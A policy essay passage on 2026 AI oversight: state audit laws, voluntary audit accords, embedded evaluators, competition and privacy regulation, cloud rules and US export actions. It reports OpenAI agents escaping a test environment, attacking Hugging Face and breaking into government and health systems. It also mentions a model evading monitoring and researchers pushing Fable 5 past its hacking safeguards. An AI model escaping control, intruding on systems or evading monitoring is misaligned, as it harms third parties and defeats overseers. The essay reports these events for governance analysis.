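- The state's emergency management agency receives incident reports. It also receives a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models the company uses internally.
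- The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The company may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

The internal-use summaries matter because a company may never sell its most capable model. But the act lets the emergency management agency and the attorney general see the audit report only with the company's redactions, which may cover trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use plus five years, so an investigator could try to obtain it later.

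Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from trusting companies' own documents to checking them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the audits would give a regulator better information without changing who has the final say. They would still help, because a company would find it harder to claim safeguards it doesn't have.

An audit tests whether a company has complied with the act, including its own framework, but not whether that framework is strict enough. One developer could restrict a model that can do half the steps needed to make a biological weapon, while another waits until a model can do 90 per cent, and both could pass. The law requires developers to explain how they incorporate national, international and industry standards, but the industry may end up writing many of those standards. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*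 (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a standards body, which would also define how companies report incidents.

The auditors also depend on the companies they audit. Illinois prohibits an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and a developer may not make payment depend on the results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Very few companies are large enough for the audit rule to apply, so an auditor that loses one client can't easily find another. A public body that assigned auditors and collected the fees would reduce this dependence. Illinois will already charge the companies fees to cover its own costs, and it could fund the audits the same way.

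Penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the larger fine equals about 48 minutes of its revenue. The act also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Bad publicity from a failed audit would probably cost a company much more than the fines, especially if it wanted to sell shares.

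The state laws rely on companies to disclose what they know and on the threat of penalties if they don't. Blocking a model is a much stronger power, and the federal government has come closest to using it, through export controls.

### Audits for the board

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety at the White House. Its main steps, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, are that companies would put strong internal controls in place, hire an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety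 measures*.

Illinois will also let companies hire their own auditors, but the state and the public will receive at least part of each report. Görgen points out that under the White House agreement, no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. A board that learns of a serious problem can therefore keep it secret.

Reports to a board could still be useful. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that they couldn't rely on what the chief executive told them, and regular reports from outsiders would have helped. How much such reports help depends on who controls the board. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and those directors could use a bad audit against management. At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can remove directors who disagree with him about a bad audit.

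The agreement may matter more as a political signal. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials had been suspicious of the groups best suited to evaluating AI, because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. The agreement endorsed outside auditors and suggested that its steps might eventually become law. But a voluntary agreement can also be a way to avoid a binding one. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

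### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies have gone further than the White House agreement by letting evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

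| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Illinois auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Whatever the audit reasonably requires |
| Company's power over publication | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Can redact for listed reasons, which it must describe |
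| Source of the access | The company's agreement | The company's agreement | State law |

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR's staff can look, ask questions and publish, but Anthropic decides whether to release a model.

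A nonprofit evaluator can still depend on a company even if it refuses the company's money. Only Anthropic can give METR access to Anthropic's unreleased models and internal records. By Emerson's definition, this gives Anthropic power over METR, even if it never threatens to withdraw the access. Anthropic also benefits from METR, because an endorsement from a respected outsider is more convincing than its own. That gives the company a strong reason not to end METR's access over a critical report. A less well-known evaluator would have much less protection, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

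METR has already publicly criticized Anthropic. Five days after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR reviewed its claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

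METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a detailed account of how a model evaded monitoring might help others do the same. METR could still tell the public that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse. A rule that guarantees evaluators the right to say how withheld evidence affects their conclusions would reveal few of a company's trade secrets, and it would be more valuable to the public than a promise to keep redactions narrow.

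Outsiders without special access can also find things a company has missed. According to Görgen, Transluce discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. Transluce is now one of OpenAI's four assessors, which should let it see much more, but it will have to agree the scope of its work with OpenAI, and OpenAI can redact its reports. Whether the public is better informed as a result depends partly on whether Transluce can still investigate OpenAI from the outside.

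### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for more than two days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the company and its controlling foundation. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of testing models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, when it knew the models were dangerous. No court has yet tested the allegations.

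Few regulators have more formal authority over an AI company than Bonta has over OpenAI. He can issue subpoenas and sue, and in 2025 he obtained conditions on the company's restructuring. Yet according to the complaint, which The Vanguard USA (2026) quotes from CyberScoop's coverage, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents, so the office can't tell how serious most of them were.

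OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem. He said the company had published a technical report and an independent report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also argued that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

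That last argument has some force. If a regulator relies on companies to disclose their failures, suing the one that disclosed the most may lead the others to disclose less. But it isn't clear that OpenAI has been especially forthcoming. According to Görgen, the company learned in August that one of its agents had broken into a portal of Australia's public health system, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, it published a list of incidents that omitted this one.

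The suit relies on California's law against unfair competition and on the claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance. Both are much broader than the new safety laws, which might not have required a report of the July attack. Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident, which closely follows California's, covers loss of control of a model if somebody dies or is hurt, harm from a catastrophe, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If agents broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone, the incident would have to fit that last description, and lawyers could dispute whether it does.

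Reporting deadlines also depend on companies noticing incidents. The 72-hour deadline in Illinois starts when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened, so a company that monitors its models badly may have nothing to report. A stricter deadline wouldn't have revealed the intrusions that Transluce found. A duty to monitor and keep records would do more to reveal incidents, particularly if an auditor could check the records against what the company reported.

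Employees may be a regulator's best source of evidence besides the company itself. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff warned managers, months before the Hugging Face attack, that nobody was adequately monitoring the new models during tests. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Illinois will protect safety staff who report such dangers to the authorities, and will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Staff who do so would give the state evidence that OpenAI didn't select, although employees with valuable stock have a strong reason to stay quiet.

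The lawsuit also gives Bonta a way to get information from OpenAI. It is more powerful than a request for cooperation because a judge can order the company to hand over documents and penalise it for refusing. But litigation is slow, and OpenAI may have replaced the models involved several times before a court decides which records the state can see.

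## Competition and privacy rules

Authorities have hardly begun to enforce AI safety laws, but they have regulated how large technology companies treat customers, rivals and personal data for much longer. Some of these rules govern only conduct, while others aim to reduce customers' dependence on these companies. Economists have measured the effects of several rules of both kinds.

### Data protection law and web trackers

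The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on 25 May 2018, mainly governs conduct. A company that handles personal data must have a legal ground, such as the person's consent, and must not handle more data than it needs. Fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. Most websites pass visitors' data to outside vendors that sell advertisements, count visitors or host videos, so the law gave websites a reason to use fewer vendors.

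Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured which vendors the websites dropped. Their sample of more than 27,000 sites combined the 2,000 most visited websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Their software opened each homepage 14 times between May and December 2018, appearing to browse from France, and recorded every vendor that the page contacted. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it. They calculated the HHI from each vendor's share of all links between websites and vendors.

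| Type of vendor | HHI before the deadline | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Web hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |
| Privacy compliance | 3,925 | 4,116 | 5,985 |

The overall index rose by 17 per cent in a week. This was only 25 points, but the overall market combines services that can't replace one another. Even the advertising index understates Google's position, because websites use several advertising vendors at once. Google's platform was on 78 per cent of sites but had only 14.5 per cent of the links.

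Johnson and colleagues therefore also looked at websites that had used both the leading vendor and a rival, then dropped one. In advertising, these sites kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time. When they left out Google and Facebook, the index for the other vendors fell slightly, so those two companies account for the whole increase.

By the end of 2018, websites were using as many vendors as before the deadline, and overall concentration had returned to its old level. This is only partly reassuring, because the gain in privacy had disappeared too. In advertising, however, sites still used 6.3 per cent fewer vendors, and the concentration index was still 6.3 per cent higher. Regulators had repeatedly criticised this industry but fined nobody in it until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Websites may have concluded that they could safely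 add vendors again.

The study by Johnson and colleagues has no comparison group, since websites outside the EU must also comply when they target people in the EU, so they put most weight on the first week. Three-quarters of the drop in vendors came within days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of another cause. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the deadline to six months after it. They also found that Google lost less business than other vendors and gained market share in advertising and analytics. The law seems to have mattered less on phones. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in how tracking was distributed among apps in the British version of Google's app store, where Google and Facebook remained dominant.

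Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the GDPR did not increase concentration. They followed 294 websites for 32 months, up to December 2019, and compared EU websites with others. The average number of trackers rose from 16.6 to 22.8 on the EU sites and from 9.3 to 19.4 on the others. If the EU sites had added as many trackers as the others, they would have had 26.7, so Miller and colleagues estimate that the law reduced tracking by about 15 per cent. Trackers from the largest providers fell by a statistically significant 2.4 per site, while trackers from smaller providers did not fall significantly.

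The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Trackers fell by 3.9 per site in total, so those from smaller providers must have fallen by about 1.6, which is well within the margin of error around 2.4. About a tenth of the comparison group's traffic came from EU users, whose data the law can also protect on those sites. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since a much larger sample of almost 30,000 websites showed a drop of only about one tracker per site.

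The studies are compatible if small vendors lost the most in the first weeks and recovered over the following year. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites the 17 per cent rise as a sign that small firms are increasingly disadvantaged. That conclusion is too strong, because the increase had disappeared by December. There is good evidence that the GDPR gave Google an early advantage, but little evidence that the advantage lasted outside advertising.

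### Why compliance can favour large companies

The usual explanation is that compliance has fixed costs. A law that costs every company €500,000 a year would cost 10 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in €5 million, and 0.01 per cent for one that takes in €5 billion. The smaller company may have to raise prices, leave the market or sell itself to a larger one.

Johnson and colleagues' results suggest a different route, because the websites chose which vendors to drop. A vendor that mishandles data exposes the website to legal risk, and checking a small vendor can take as much work as checking a large one. A cautious website therefore keeps the vendor it earns the most from or expects to have the best lawyers. Visitors might also consent more readily to large companies whose names they recognise. But the index rose by 25 points both on sites with a tool for handling consent or cookie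 notices and on sites without one, so consent probably wasn't the main reason.

The GDPR also enlarged the market for privacy compliance vendors. Websites' use of these vendors more than doubled during 2018, although it remained rare, and the market became much more concentrated. A law that requires AI companies to hire auditors could similarly enlarge and concentrate the auditing market.

Legislators set size thresholds to avoid burdening small companies. The American state laws on frontier AI, for example, reserve their strictest duties for the largest developers. A threshold spares companies below it the fixed cost of compliance, but they may still lose cautious customers. A hospital may prefer a large AI supplier with a published safety framework to an exempt start-up without one, and the law will have helped make such frameworks standard. A threshold also gives a company just below it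 a reason to stay below it.

No study appears to have measured whether AI laws increase concentration. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a theoretical paper, repeats an argument from earlier work that compliance costs can do so. The EU's AI Act would be a better test than the American state laws, because its duties also apply to small companies. Researchers could copy Johnson and colleagues' method and record which AI suppliers businesses use just before and just after a deadline. They would have to start before the deadline, because nobody can reconstruct the earlier data afterward.

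Loosening privacy law could favour large companies too. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, backed a change to the GDPR that would generally let companies process personal data for AI without consent. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, critics argue that even with this freedom, most European companies lack the data and capital to compete with American ones. The Council still has to negotiate the text with the European Parliament. But the same package would also let public bodies charge very large companies higher fees for reusing public data, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

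### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers for running an important gateway between businesses and users. The Commission normally presumes that a large company's platform is such a gateway if it has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and more than 10,000 business users a year. Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for some of their other services.

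A gatekeeper may not favour its own products over a rival's in rankings, a practice called self-preferencing. If the rule applied to a cloud provider's catalogue of AI models, the provider could not list its own model first just because it owned the model. Gatekeepers must also make certain services interoperable. For example, a phone's operating system has to let other companies' devices and software use the same features as the gatekeeper's own. Under the data portability rules, users can move their data elsewhere and access it continuously, free of charge. A gatekeeper also may not use private data from its business customers to compete with them.

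A ban on self-preferencing restricts how a platform behaves but leaves sellers as dependent on it as before. To enforce the ban, a regulator has to work out why an algorithm ranked one product above another. Portability and interoperability duties reduce dependence directly. They still need enforcement, since a company can provide an export tool that technically works but that nobody can use.

Penalties are far higher than under the American AI safety laws. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches. If a company breaks the rules systematically, the Commission can order it to sell part of its business.

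### The case against Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

The DMA has covered cloud computing from the start, but the Commission has yet to designate any company as a gatekeeper for its cloud. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) describes three investigations opened on 18 November 2025. In two, the Commission set out to determine whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeepers even though they fall short of the numerical thresholds. In the third, it set out to assess whether the DMA's existing duties can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing. That question is reasonable, since legislators wrote the rules mainly with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind.

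On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, their cloud services, AWS and Azure, should be regulated. According to the Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), AWS and Azure have large, entrenched user bases and seem to benefit from lock-in and high switching costs. Their AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor when businesses choose a cloud, and the two companies appear to keep much of the extra demand that AI creates. The Commission therefore treats AI as a reason to regulate the cloud, although it has not accused either company of breaking a rule.

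Amazon replied that competition among European clouds is healthy and that the EU's rules overlap. Microsoft objected that regulators were ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. According to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, AWS has 30 per cent of the European market and Azure 25 per cent, which is a case for starting with them. But Microsoft's objection has some merit for AI, since Anthropic has promised to spend more with Google than with either Amazon or Microsoft. Market share in ordinary cloud services is the wrong test if the aim is to regulate the clouds AI developers can't do without.

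By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a final decision. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules*, published on 30 November, cites two people with direct knowledge who expected the Commission to designate both services within weeks. They said the companies would face conditions beyond the existing duties, but gave no details. The companies would have six months to comply, so customers are unlikely to see much change before mid-2027.

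Those undisclosed conditions may matter most. Portable data is of limited use to a business whose software relies on a database that only one cloud offers. A useful condition might require each cloud to support common interfaces for such services, though the companies could fairly object that standard interfaces make it harder to offer something new. These duties also don't add computing power, so a developer with the legal right to leave AWS will still have to stay if every other cloud is full.

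### The Data Act and the cost of leaving

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud companies of every size. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, providers may charge departing customers no more than the direct costs of the move until January 2027. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all, and the ban includes egress fees for moving a departing customer's data out.

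The ban covers less than its name suggests. The legal definition of switching charges, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, excludes ordinary service fees and penalties for ending a contract early. Suppose a company with 500 terabytes of data wants to leave a provider that charges 8 cents a gigabyte to take data out. It has two years left on a contract worth €1 million a year, and the penalty for leaving is half the remaining amount. Rewriting its software for the new cloud would take €400,000 of staff time. (All of these figures are invented.)

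| Cost of leaving | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the data | €40,000 | €0 |
| Early termination penalty | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Rewriting software | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Total | €1,440,000 | €1,400,000 |

The ban would reduce this company's cost of leaving by less than 3 per cent. It would help more if the company had a lot of data and little custom software, or if its contract were about to end. In TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees*, OVHcloud, a French cloud company that would gain customers if switching were easier, similarly complains that the main obstacles are proprietary data formats, software built around one provider's services, and staff who know only one system.

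Other parts of the act deal with some of these problems. One provision, which Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires providers to publish which services are very costly or impossible to switch away from. This would be most useful to customers choosing a cloud, who could see the cost of leaving before they built anything. Unlike the DMA, the switching rules have no exemption for small providers, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*, though pending amendments may affect this. Small providers must pay to comply but probably gain overall, because they have fewer customers to lose and more to win.

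The act also treats using two clouds at once differently from leaving one, and still lets providers pass on the cost of moving data between clouds that a customer uses side by side. Google has chosen not to charge for these transfers, and Computer Weekly reports that it launched a free service for them in response to the act. An AI company may benefit more from using two clouds at once than from the right to leave one, because already using a second cloud makes its threat to move work elsewhere believable.

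Some providers had dropped their exit fees well before the deadline, which shows that a law can change behaviour before it takes full effect. Their early move also suggests that the fees weren't what kept most customers in place, since companies seldom voluntarily give up their main source of power.

### Choice screens and default search engines

Regulators have tried to reduce reliance on default software by making people choose. In 2009 Microsoft agreed to show European users of Windows a screen offering several web browsers instead of giving them only Internet Explorer. People had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by November 2010. Microsoft then left the screen out of an update to Windows 7 for 14 months, and about 15 million users did not see it. The European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for this in 2013. Internet Explorer was already losing users to Firefox and Chrome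 before the screen appeared, so it's hard to tell how much of its decline the screen caused.

Later choice screens covered search engines on Android phones, and economists have better estimates of their effects. In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo estimate that intervention reduced Google's share by less than one percentage point in Europe and by more than ten in Russia. Many Russians already used a strong alternative, Yandex, on their computers. Europeans could also choose another search engine, but few wanted one. Emerson's theory predicts this, because a legal right to choose doesn't reduce dependence much if people think the alternatives are worse.

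People may be wrong about the alternatives, however. In a 2025 experiment with American computer users, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott and colleagues found that asking Google users to choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. But among those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep using it. Trying a second AI model would probably also change more minds than seeing it on a list, and a business can do so cheaply if its software isn't tied to the first.

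The United States has gone further in its case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. The government asked him to make Google sell its browser, Chrome. In September 2025 he refused, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts for Google Search, Chrome and the AI assistant Gemini. Google may still pay to be the default, but only under contracts of up to a year. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

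The order addresses both conduct and dependence by banning Google's exclusive contracts and requiring it to share data that its rivals would otherwise lack. Mehta showed restraint partly because he thought AI chatbots had already made search more competitive. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to pause the data sharing in the meantime, and the government appealed in February. Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Google's data to Microsoft would have only a limited effect on market shares. If they are right, sharing data will matter more to new companies that have almost none than to Bing.

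### Separating telephone companies

Telephone companies provide the longest record of attempts to separate a network from the businesses that rely on it. In 1956 AT&T, which owned the Bell telephone system, settled an American antitrust suit by agreeing to license its existing patents without royalties, and it was not broken up. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) finds that other companies then built more on Bell's inventions, but only outside telecommunications. The main customers for telephone equipment were Bell's own telephone companies, which bought from Bell, so the patents were of little use to rivals with few other buyers.

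The government got a structural remedy in its next case. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone networks, which became seven regional companies, and kept its long-distance and equipment businesses. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines, so customers of AT&T's rivals no longer had to dial a long string of extra digits. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to about half by the mid-1990s. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that telecommunications patenting by American inventors rose by 19 per cent after the break-up, and that companies unrelated to Bell drove the increase.

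The effects of the break-up and equal access are hard to separate because they were introduced together. The break-up removed the local networks' reason to favour AT&T, and equal access gave AT&T's rivals a usable connection to customers. Neither gave households a choice of local telephone company, and local service remained a monopoly in most places. The seven local companies later recombined. By 2006 one of them, SBC, had bought three of the others and its former parent, AT&T, whose name it took.

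Britain tried something milder in 2006, when BT, the former state monopoly, moved its local network into a division called Openreach, which had to treat BT's rivals and BT's own retail business equally. At the end of 2005, rivals were renting about 200,000 lines on which they installed their own equipment. Three years later they were renting more than five million. The regulator, Ofcom, had also reduced the price of those lines, so separation can't explain all of the growth. *Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) found that competition over BT's lines increased the number of households with broadband only in the early years, but continued to improve the quality of service.

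In 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because its Openreach division had misused contract terms to cut the compensation it owed to other providers for late installations. That year BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board, but BT still owns it and sets its overall budget. The separation made discrimination against other providers easier to detect, but BT would still profit from it.

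### Khan's case for separating platforms from commerce

Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the FTC, argued for a return to full separation in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). She points to the conflict of interest in a dominant platform such as Amazon's marketplace, which sells access to businesses and also competes with them. It can copy their successful products, rank its own higher or make their access slightly worse. A rule against discrimination doesn't remove this motive, and a regulator has to catch the platform repeatedly using information that the platform controls. If the platform can't own competing businesses, it has much less to gain from discriminating.

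Khan points out that American law used to do this often. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because railways that owned coal mines could overcharge other mines for transport. Later rules separated banks from ordinary commerce and restricted television networks' ownership of the programmes they broadcast. Legislators wanted to promote efficiency, but also to protect the variety of news and culture and to stop private companies from gaining too much power over everyone else.

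The main economic objection to separation is that it can raise prices. Suppose a platform's costs are 2 for each unit of computing, and customers buy 10 − p units of an AI service at price p. A single company that owns both the platform and the service earns the most by charging 6. If two separate monopolies own them, the platform charges the service 6, and the service adds its own margin and charges customers 8, which economists call double marginalisation.

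| Arrangement | Price to customers | Units sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns both | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Separate platform, one service | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Separate platform, many competing services | 6 | 4 | 16 |

In the second row, customers pay more and the companies earn less. The problem disappears in the last row, where competing services add no margin of their own. The cost of separation therefore depends on how much the businesses that use the platform compete, and separation is meant to protect that competition. Companies can also avoid double marginalisation without merging, for example by agreeing on a fixed fee plus a low price per unit.

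Separation can also prevent a company from designing its products together. Google designs its AI chips and models side by side, and splitting them might make both worse, though nobody has a good estimate of that loss. Separation is also difficult because developers use platforms' money as well as their computing power. In November 2024, as part of the search case, the US government proposed forcing Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would harm it, and the government dropped the demand in March 2025. The sale would have made Anthropic less dependent on Google, but Anthropic would have lost one of its main investors.

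The other serious objection is that separation is hard to enforce. Three years after Congress passed the railway rule, the Supreme Court decided that it did not stop a railway from carrying coal for a company whose shares the railway owned, so railways could keep their mines by putting them in subsidiaries. Khan attributes much of the decline of separation to judges and regulators coming to see mergers between suppliers and customers as mostly harmless. Her approach would need regulators to maintain a clear rule for decades, under pressure from companies with a great deal to gain from exceptions. That would still be less work for them than enforcing a conduct rule that requires a new investigation each time a platform changes its algorithm.

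AI would make the line between a platform and the products that compete on it harder to draw. Amazon rents out computing power, designs chips, runs databases, sells other companies' models through its cloud and develops its own. A rule could plausibly stop it from developing models while it sells those of other companies, but it is less clear whether a database with built-in AI is part of the platform or a competing product. Separation also leaves customers as dependent on the platform as before. A cloud provider with no models of its own would have less reason to favour one developer over another, but it could still raise prices for all of them.

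## State authority and national AI sovereignty

Competition authorities act as referees between companies. But governments also buy AI, control its export and need it for their own defence, and in these roles they are not neutral. In June 2026 the US government used its export powers to take two AI models off the market. A developer can be legally independent of its investors and suppliers and still be unable to refuse its own government. A state can likewise be legally sovereign and still depend on foreign suppliers. India's parliament can pass any AI law it chooses, but it has little power over an American company that stops serving Indian customers.

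### An executive order and its disclaimer

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. President Donald Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the US National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

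All of this is voluntary for the companies. One clause rules out reading the section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That clause applies only to its own section, and other clauses preserve the powers departments already have by law and prevent anyone from using the order as grounds to sue the government. The clause therefore did not restrict the Commerce Department's existing power to control exports.

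### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

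The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to perform hacking tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do this, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders said the same in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

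Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It restored Mythos 5 only for approved American organisations.

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but the Commerce Department has said that potential access to something that doesn't exist yet doesn't count, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out. That is a problem for a theory that relies on answers a model has yet to generate. The models themselves also had no control category, because in May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the rule that would have created one.

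Anthropic got Fable 5 back through a private agreement, so a strong legal argument was of little immediate use to it. At its average revenue for the first half of 2026, the company would have taken in around $1.7 billion over the nineteen-day shutdown. If the shutdown cost it 1 per cent of that, a figure assumed for illustration, it lost $17 million, more than five times the largest fine under Illinois's AI safety law.

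### Licensing in practice

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to this kind of access process becoming the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

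Conner (2026), in the October Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, an argument he sets out in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created A De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He writes that no single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After the Fable order, every developer knows what could happen if it refuses a request. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders can't check which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

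The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly describes the order as, in practice, an involuntary preapproval regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the shutdown the worst kind of licensing because it came after the release and followed no evident rule.

By contrast, an analysis on the legal site Just Security stresses that the order creates no mandatory system and that the administration could not lawfully create one without a statute. It predicts that courts would immediately block any attempt. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order's disclaimer rules out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It also argues that the government's benchmark lays groundwork that a mandatory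 system would need.

Just Security is right about formal authority, since no law requires a developer to ask permission, but Conner is describing actual power. The Fable 5 case looks more like a product recall than licensing, because a licensed company must wait for approval and Anthropic had already released the model when the government said no. GPT-5.6 is better evidence for Conner, because OpenAI objected, waited and launched widely only after officials agreed. It is still one case, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government. A developer that refused a request and released its model without being punished would be strong evidence against Conner.

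Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. People in this dispute disagree about who should hold that power and under what rules, but few object to the power itself.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic had already refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, after months of negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. He did so under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

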